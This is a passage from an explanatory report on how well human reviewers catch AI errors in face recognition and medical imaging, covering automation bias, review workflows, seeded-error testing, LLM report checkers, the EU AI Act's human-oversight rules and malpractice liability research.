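Rare targets may affect reviewers at work less than people in laboratories, because most reviewers rarely learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after every search, since this kept reminding them that targets were rare. In some experiments with road hazards and cancer cells, the effect appeared only with such feedback. But a reviewer who sees a model return "match" hundreds of times in a row also learns that impostors are rare.

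### Few experiments have realistic error rates

Most experiments on human review of AI contain far more AI errors than a reviewer would meet at work. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases in the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, and in 43% of the X-ray examinations used by Rainey and colleagues. By contrast, on the kind of images that governments use, current face recognition software can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers.

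Errors that leave a cancer unmarked are also rare in screening. In the imaginary programme of 10,000 women, about one in every 1,170 unmarked scans would contain a cancer. Taib and colleagues put 14 such cancers in a set of 60 mammograms. Removing the easy cases from screening would not close this gap. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes an editorial by Wolfe, which points out that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer and that removing half of the cases would raise this only to 0.8%.

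In ordinary work, reviewers therefore probably catch a smaller share of the model's errors, and override a smaller share of its correct answers, than they do in experiments where errors are frequent. This makes it hard to tell from those experiments alone whether reviewing a very accurate model does more good than harm.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* took the opposite approach and used a face matcher that made no errors. The 110 Londoners in its two main experiments judged 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people. They rated each pair alone and then again with the matcher's answer. The researchers had told them that the matcher was more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. People often overruled the matcher, always wrongly because e was zero. They did better with its help than alone, but nobody matched its perfect score.

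Half of the participants saw only the matcher's verdict, and the other half saw its similarity score for the faces. Both groups were equally good at telling matches from impostors. Those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and made more errors on impostors. Because they couldn't see the score, they also changed their confidence by about the same amount whether it was near the matcher's threshold or far from it.

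In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people may overrule a reliable system because they are responsible for the decision and want to contribute to it. It adds that people tend to underestimate how accurate such systems are, even when they have seen the statistics.

### Which errors remain as models improve

If better models first stop making the mistakes that people find obvious, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. This seems to happen with false face matches, since the reviewers tested by Edakoth and colleagues caught a smaller share of those that passed a strict threshold. The hardest pairs were also harder for people than those in a recent version of a standard face-matching test (d′ of 1.24 versus about 1.7). Experts and volunteers had helped choose the pairs in that test, so the algorithms were better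 than people at finding strangers whom people confuse.

Barragan and colleagues point out that false negatives, in which an algorithm fails to recognise someone, can result from a poor photograph, an injury or a face mask, and that a person can often see the cause at once. They suspect that earlier evidence that people and face matchers work well together came mainly from errors of this kind. A reviewer may therefore be much more useful for checking the travellers an automatic gate rejects than those it accepts.

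Some images are hard for both people and models. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (2025) found that people could correct one model's mistakes more easily than mistakes that two models shared. If two models with different weaknesses both confuse a pair of faces, the faces probably do look alike.

General-purpose models still make mistakes that are easier to see. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mostly miscounting objects or misjudging a position, direction or path.

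People and models struggled with different kinds of questions. On the candidate questions, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%. On the final exam, the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions. The two sets of questions differed, and the researchers had written all of them to make models fail, so only the order of the categories is comparable. That order still suggests that people can help most with a language model's answers about images, where these models make most of their remaining mistakes.

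Reviewers can make mistakes even on easy questions. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the questions tested from the final exam, fewer than the best models did. If a reviewer with that accuracy replaced a model's answer with her own whenever they differed, she would raise the error rate from between 2% and 4% to about 9%. She could do better by recounting only when she had a reason to doubt the model, but she wouldn't always have one when the model was wrong. Of the models' wrong answers, 40% were near misses, such as counts that were off by one.

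Once people know the model's answer, they may also miss errors they could otherwise easily see. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), a simulated face matcher erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people judged correctly. Participants still often failed to correct its errors, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

### When a person and a model can beat either alone

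A person and a model can do better together than either does alone only if they make different mistakes and there is some way to tell who is right when they disagree. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 images and the person is wrong on 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about two images, so choosing the right answer every time they disagree would cut the errors from 20 to about two. But the person is also wrong on about 98 images that the model gets right, so she will add more errors than she removes unless she knows when to distrust her own judgment. If the model fails only on images that she also gets wrong, she can't remove any errors.

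In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used 4,800 noisy photographs to measure how much the judgments of people and classifiers overlap. The correlation, based on answers and confidence, was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, and about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. Their software combined a person's label and confidence with a classifier's scores, and the result was often more accurate than a combination of two people or two classifiers.

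Pairing a person with a classifier worked only if the two were not too far apart in accuracy. When one is much better, the other adds little on most images, and a second person or classifier like the better one may be more useful. People paired with AlexNet, an early classifier, did not always beat two people.

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers that outperformed people overall still made different mistakes than people did. A simple algorithm for teaming people with AI did better than people alone, AI alone or a pair of AI models.

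Both studies used an algorithm to combine the answers. They show that people have information that a good model lacks, but not that a reviewer with the final say will use it well.

### How reviewers and models perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems. The tasks ranged well beyond images, so the paper reported each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations.

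| Comparison | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI's help than alone, but when the AI was more accurate than they were, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same display and the same AI accuracy of 73% for several tasks. People alone classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, and with the AI they reached 90%, better than either alone. They spotted only 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

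The results behind these averages varied greatly between experiments. Comparing a pair with its higher-scoring member is also slightly unfair to the pair, because that member may have scored higher partly by luck. The AI in the bird and hotel experiments was wrong 27% of the time, so neither experiment directly tested a model that is rarely wrong. The break-even condition suggests that the losses would be larger with such a model unless people also overruled it much less often.

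An October 2026 update reached the same conclusion with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But the two analyses share almost none of their studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

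The experiment with four commercial chest X-ray tools was closer to hospital work. EMJ reports that five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients, once without AI and once with each tool. Because the researchers took patients as they came, the tools made mistakes at roughly their normal rate. Accuracy did not improve overall. For fluid around the lungs and for lung nodules, extra false positives lowered accuracy for several combinations of radiologist and tool. Four of the five radiologists nevertheless became more confident.

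That experiment compared radiologists with and without AI. EMJ doesn't report how the tools performed alone or how many of their errors the radiologists rejected. The standard of truth was the patient's final clinical report, with CT findings where available. If a tool found something real that the report had missed, a radiologist who agreed with the tool could have been marked wrong.

A large Swedish trial had better results. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it also helped them detect suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The first row of the table comes from *European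 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was slightly lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

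Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, or never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

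MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can use AI to find more cancers with less work. It doesn't show how well radiologists catch the AI's errors, because very different catch rates could produce the same result. If the radiologists accepted every correct mark and the AI marked 80% of the cancers, they would need to find only 2.5% of the rest to reach the trial's sensitivity of 80.5%. If the AI marked 65%, they would need to find 44% of the rest. The trial also had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. To calculate a catch rate, researchers would have to compare the AI's marks on each mammogram with the radiologists' decisions and the woman's eventual diagnosis.

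## Which ways of organising review catch more errors?

The result of the Swedish mammography trial depended on how the programme organised its work as well as on the software. Researchers have proposed many other ways for people and models to share a task. Most are meant either to keep reviewers' judgement independent of the model's or to direct their attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong.

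### Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who form their own answer before seeing the AI's can still be swayed by it. Pesapane advises radiologists to read each scan before opening the AI's output, to guard against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen before forming one's own. But in his team's experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they had read the mammogram first as when they had not. The pathology experts tested by Aubreville also gave their own estimate first, and on average they still moved about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not that improved their answer.

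*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of animals for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers at once, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The last two rows of the table cover findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

| Accuracy | AI shown at once | Own reading first |
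|---|---|---|
| All findings | 91% | 90% |
| Clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer seems to have weakened the AI's influence, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Radiologists who read first revised only about 5% of their answers that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI alone was right on 94% of all findings. They took no longer over each image, but the benefit was small. Their four-point advantage on the AI's errors could easily be chance, because the groups were so small.

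In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first. Twelve radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The order mattered mainly when the AI's answer came with a heatmap. With heatmaps, the less specialised radiologists scored 83% if they saw the AI's answer first and 73% if they read the scan first. Without heatmaps, they scored 81% and 84% respectively. Seeing a heatmap after a first reading seems to have led some radiologists to abandon correct answers.

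An initial answer is still useful as a record, because it shows how the AI changed a decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees who changed their category after seeing the AI gave a reason. Some said it had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than themselves. A supervisor would want to know which reason a trainee had.

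### Using AI as a second reader

A hospital can keep the first reading fully independent of the AI by running the AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. The AI then checks for the radiologist's mistakes. If it misses a cancer, the patient is no worse off, because the radiologist has already searched the whole image without it.

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used commercial software to check radiologists' reports on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software searched each image for problems such as lung nodules and collapsed lungs, compared the results with the findings in the signed report, and flagged any mismatch. It flagged 5,289 X-rays (21.1%). A radiologist who worked for the software company dismissed all but 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those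 as clinically relevant misses, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. Twenty-five of the misses were lung nodules, including a metastasis in a patient whose X-ray had been reported as normal.

The company's radiologist had to check about 150 flags for each confirmed miss, but spent only about three seconds on each flag. The whole job took less than five hours, or under nine minutes per confirmed miss. Working that fast makes it easier to overlook real misses, and dismissing 99% of flags creates the conditions for the prevalence effect. The hospitals' radiologists looked only at the 47 cases that remained, so the 0.1% is a minimum. Topff and colleagues cite earlier studies of similar mixes of patients in which radiologists disagreed with one another on 1% to 3% of cases.

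The AI can also alert radiologists before the report is final. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. If a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Among the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the software, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 204 had cancer. Two radiologists read every mammogram, so the other one might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

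After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, and it did not recall more women when AI was used. But radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment did not account for. Radiologists also spent longer on mammograms that the software rated highly suspicious (a median of 99 seconds) than on those it left unclassified (30 seconds).

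### Sending only doubtful cases to people

It may be better to divide cases between people and an AI than to have people combine the AI's judgement with their own, because they may do this badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew, although both came partly from the same image.

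One way to divide the cases is by the model's uncertainty, which software often measures as entropy. If p is the model's estimated probability of cancer, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50%, about 0.47 when p is 10%, and about 0.08 when p is 1%. The system decides the low-entropy cases on its own and sends the rest to people.

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of this idea by Sarah Verboom and colleagues. They used 41,469 past examinations from the Dutch screening programme, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The AI was certain enough to decide 38% of examinations alone. The system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, with almost the same number of recalls. The radiologists'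 decisions came from old records, so the test assumes that they would have read the doubtful cases just as well if they saw only those.

This approach can't catch confident errors. If a model gives a mammogram with a tumour a 1% probability of cancer, its entropy is 0.08, the same as for a healthy woman's scan with that score, so nobody looks at it. Verboom warned that neural networks "tend to be overconfident in their predictions". A model that has learned a spurious correlation may be especially confident when it is wrong, such as when a husky appears in deep snow. In the Dutch test, the AI would have confidently cleared one woman whose early cancer was found only because the second radiologist disagreed with the first.

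A programme can estimate how many of the AI's high-confidence errors it misses by having people check a random sample of the high-confidence cases. But if it samples one in 20, it will catch at most about one in 20 of those errors.

Another option is to show radiologists every case and tell them when to rely on the AI. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one such system, presented at RSNA's December conference. It sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives, and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should use their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% according to the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and the area under the curve did not differ significantly.

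This striking increase in sensitivity came from a test that was very different from ordinary screening. When radiologists without AI judged a mammogram to be clear, they were right only 66.4% of the time, which is possible only if a large share of the women had cancer. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger studies with more varied groups of women. The guidance could also make some AI errors harder to catch, because radiologists have more reason to accept a wrong prediction when it is labelled "reliable".

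### Teaching reviewers where the model fails

Reviewers might catch more errors if they knew what kinds to expect. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a training exercise with 234 people, though on text instead of images. Participants used an AI to help them tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some first completed a debugging exercise with eight reviews, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. They corrected the highlighted words that supposedly explained the AI's answer, said whether the answer was right, and received immediate feedback.

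Participants who did the exercise then relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. They may have concluded from so many errors that the AI was poor. Fake reviews are also hard for people to spot, so participants who distrusted the AI had little else to base their judgments on.

Training might work better on images if it teaches reviewers about a fault they can see. The second readers in Sossavi's experiment had some training of this kind, which may have helped them dismiss the AI's false alarms. But they all had it, so the experiment can't show how much difference it made. A general warning is probably not enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

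Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a one-line note whenever they disagree with the AI. After a year, a department would have a list of the tool's failures there to use in teaching, with very little extra work. But the list would omit errors that nobody noticed, including cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An organisation can test whether its reviewers miss errors by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs. The share of these that a reviewer rejects is an estimate of her catch rate. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues shows that a hospital can also use this method.

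Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs a day, including two with errors planted to test her (seeded errors). After 50 working days, she has seen 100 seeded errors. If she has rejected 70 of them, her catch rate is about 70%, give or take nine percentage points. A shorter test with 25 seeded errors would have a margin of about 18 points. The organisation also needs a reliable way to remove each seeded error before anyone acts on it.

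Seeding errors can change the catch rate it is meant to measure, because it makes errors more common. If the model is wrong once in 100 outputs and a reviewer checks 200 outputs a day, two seeded errors a day double the number she meets. That may make her more alert, which helps while seeding continues, but her measured catch rate would then overstate the share of errors she catches without it.

Seeded errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI systems that write and test software, proposes a ratio that applies equally well to images:

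ρ = miss rate on the model's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors

A security office might seed the face matches a reviewer checks with random pairs of strangers. If she misses 5% of those pairs, and a later audit shows that she misses 20% of the algorithm's own false matches, then ρ, the ratio of the second rate to the first, is 4. The algorithm's false matches are harder to catch because they involve people who look alike, so the office should seed errors that the algorithm has actually made.

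### Using a second AI to check reports

Language models can proofread radiology reports much faster than people can. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 95,582 real reports, 4.6% of which contained errors such as confusing left and right. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about two older American models.

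| Test | Errors | Found by AI | Found by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 335 real errors | 96% | 45% to 67% |
| Shen and colleagues | 64 planted errors | 84% (61% without examples in the prompt) | 52% to 94% |
| Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues | 1,024 planted errors | 66.5% (GPT-4.1), 54% (Llama 3.3) | Not tested |

(Wang and colleagues counted an error as found only if the reader also put it in the right category.)

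The choice of models and prompts probably explains part of the disagreement. Shen and colleagues raised DeepSeek-R1's score by more than 20 points just by including six sample reports in its instructions, whereas Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues gave their models no examples. The errors also differed. GPT-4.1 did worst on physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, detecting only 46% of them in CT reports and 34% in MRI reports.

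False alarms vary just as much. In Wang's test, 90% of the reports that Qwen3 flagged contained an error. When Shen and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 real emergency reports, it found 117 errors, but only 56.5% of its flags were correct. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks its own findings. This raised its share of correct flags from 6.3% to 15.9%, which still left more than five false alarms for every real error it found.

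These checkers read only the text. If a radiologist overlooks a lung nodule and writes a consistent report of clear lungs, a text checker can't detect the mistake. The same is true if an AI draft describes a fracture that isn't there and draws a conclusion that matches it. Even some of the errors that Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues planted may have been undetectable. One moved a brain lesion from the right side to the left. If the report mentioned the side only once, nobody could notice the change without the image.

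The software tested by Topff and colleagues compares the report with the image, so it can find an overlooked nodule. But only 0.7% of its flags identified a confirmed, clinically relevant miss. A department could use text checks for wording errors and image checks for missed findings, as long as it budgets for someone to review the image flags.

A second AI adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one model writes an error into 5% of reports and a checker misses 10% of errors in general. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of reports keep an error, but if the checker misses half of the first model's errors, 2.5% do. Ghanem cites research showing that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A checker from another company may not solve this, because it may have learned from much the same data.

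### Choosing a model whose errors people can see

A less accurate model can be the better one to give reviewers if they catch more of its errors. Suppose model A is wrong on 2% of images and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, while model B is wrong on 2.5% and reviewers catch 70%. After review, model A's errors remain in 1.2% of images and model B's in 0.75%. If reviewers wrongly override both models equally often, B is the better choice. Edakoth and colleagues suggested the same about face recognition algorithms.

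A buyer can also change which errors a single model makes by moving its threshold. Taib and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds with the reader in mind, because the AI's missed cancers did more harm than its false alarms. With a lower threshold, the AI would mark more healthy tissue but miss fewer cancers. This would suit experienced readers better than trainees, who were easily swayed by false alarms in the aneurysm experiment.

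Well-written explanations from an AI model can lead readers to accept its errors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 experiment in which ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from OpenAI's models. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. In one case, four of five readers accepted the wrong tumour type after the model gave a persuasive account of the scan. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

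To compare models in this way, a buyer would have to collect a large sample of each model's errors, mix them with correct outputs, and have its own reviewers judge the full set. This takes more work than comparing vendors' accuracy figures, and the buyer would need to repeat it after major updates.

### Which remedies have faced real errors at realistic rates?

AI second readers and report checkers have the best evidence from everyday work, but they mostly looked for human errors. Verboom's team used real screening examinations, but no radiologist worked under the new system. The training exercise and the three-zone guidance have had only small or artificial tests. *Who Goes First?* used a real model's mistakes but had only 19 participants.

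The German screening programme provides rare evidence of how people handle an AI's misses when these occur at their natural rate. Besides showing alerts, the software tagged more than half of all mammograms as "normal". In the group that used AI, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with this tag, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, the software also rated 107,164 mammograms "normal" but showed the rating to nobody, and radiologists found 25 cancers among them, or 2.3 per 10,000.

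This difference fits Taib's finding that readers miss more cancers when the AI has marked nothing. But it is only just larger than chance would easily produce, and the women in the two groups may have differed. Radiologists also sent about 5% of these mammograms for a second discussion in both groups, which suggests the tag did not make them careless. Cancers that surface between screening rounds should help settle the question, because there should be more of them among the women whose radiologists saw the tag if it led radiologists to miss cancers.

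If every "normal" mammogram had been cleared without human review, screening would have missed those 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group and recalled 15% fewer women. Radiologists would have had almost 155,000 fewer mammograms to read.

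## How much can laws and AI safety plans rely on human reviewers?

The law may require human review even where it adds little, as the German figures suggest is the case for many mammograms. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some uses of face recognition and much of the AI that reads medical scans. AI safety researchers also count on people to check systems far more capable than an image classifier.

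### What Article 14 requires

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
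- override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

All of these make it easier to catch errors, but Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't tell anyone to measure one.

The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Under the original schedule, every rule would have applied by 2 August 2027. An amending law from July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems, citing late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements. It also relaxed a general duty on training, so organisations must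 take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Article 26 still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training.

### Verification by two people

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

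The rule has large gaps. According to the wording in Statewatch's *Annex I*, it doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who he claims to be, so a passport gate falls outside it. It also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A police search like the one that led to Robert Williams's arrest is an obvious case for a second opinion, yet national law could exempt it. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists software that identifies public figures in media archives as an example of remote biometric identification, so an archive would need two people to confirm a match even if the police were exempt.

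The two people may also be less independent than the rule suggests. An introductory passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system.

How much the additional reviewer helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each accepts a share m of false matches, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, then

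share of false matches that both accept = m² + r × m(1 − m)

In the table, each reviewer accepts 21% of false matches and rejects 33% of true ones, the same rates as untrained people had on the hardest face pairs.

| Correlation between their mistakes | False matches that both accept | True matches that at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 44% |
| 1 | 21% | 33% |

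If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second reviewer catches about four fifths of the errors that the first would let through. This falls to about two fifths if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. She also adds wrongful rejections, because both reviewers have to confirm a match. The figures in the last column would be much lower with ordinary true matches, but the extra safety would still mean rejecting more correct matches.

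Two reviewers will inevitably make some of the same errors, because strangers who look alike will look alike to both of them. How many more errors they share depends on how the deployer organises the work. Both reviewers may know that the software has declared a match, which makes people more willing to accept one. The second reviewer may also know what the first decided. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists who could see a previous reader's marks caught only 38% of the cancers that reader had missed. A deployer could hide the first reviewer's decision and mix in pairs that the software did not match, so that neither reviewer can assume the answer is probably "yes".

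### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that Article 14 appears to be the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will be easy to enforce, partly because it places the duty on providers alone, when deployers should bear it instead or at least share it. Providers control the software's design and instructions, but deployers have much more control over tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which also affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26, although that article doesn't mention automation bias.

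A provider might try to comply with Article 14 by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this shouldn't be enough, because the law requires oversight to be effective. A regulator who agreed would need evidence that the warning had failed.

Awareness is a state of mind, and courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases. But a single bad decision isn't enough to show that automation bias caused it. An investigator needs many decisions and some idea of what the reviewer would have done without the AI, which usually requires an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. The experts could examine what the deployer had told its reviewers and check the times in the system's logs for signs of inattention. A log like OpenVeil's, with a median of 0.6 seconds per frame, would give them something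 to ask about, though it wouldn't prove that the reviewer had made a mistake.

The investigator also needs to know the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software that its provider considers fair if it selects women at 80% or more of the rate for men. If the software invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which falls short of the provider's standard. But a reviewer may reasonably judge the process fair, and discrimination law may use a different test. This is less of a problem with images, because a biopsy can often show whether a mark was cancer.

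Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite bias, in which people trust software too little. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to overcorrect. If the model is accurate, this could lead to more errors in total.

Even real awareness may not help much. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid was fallible, and followed most of its wrong instructions anyway.

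### The legal risk of overruling AI

Reviewers also have to consider what will happen to them if they wrongly disagree with an AI system. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November report for the news outlet Axios, describes research in which mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had overruled a correct AI.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the main study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version had no AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality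 or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told how often such a system is wrong.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case. In the brain bleed case, about 56% of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI found it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI found the cancer.

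Jurors who reacted this way may have been reasonable. If software found the bleed, the scan must have contained some sign of it, so a careful radiologist might have seen it too. But a correct flag looks much more convincing in court than it did among hundreds of false alarms. Telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more lenient toward the radiologist, perhaps because it reminded them of those false alarms. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

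Bernstein's team then tested whether blame depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI flag and missed a brain bleed. In one version, she read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient when she read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice. Penn State describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient, but the counts show a 41% increase.

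The patient's outcome was equally bad in both versions, so the additional reading reduced only the blame. A hospital might adopt this reading for legal protection, but its radiologists might still catch few additional AI errors, since there is only weak evidence that an initial reading helps them reject wrong advice.

These were mock cases, and most real malpractice claims settle out of court. Neither experiment included a case in which a radiologist followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through needless tests. If jurors are more forgiving of that mistake, a radiologist who wants to avoid a lawsuit has reason to follow flags she doesn't believe. Two of the readers in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues said they would do so. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that biases of this kind make disagreeing with AI too risky.

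A larger experiment found a similar effect outside imaging. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case where chemotherapy had harmed a cancer patient. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. The table groups the results by the dose the patient received.

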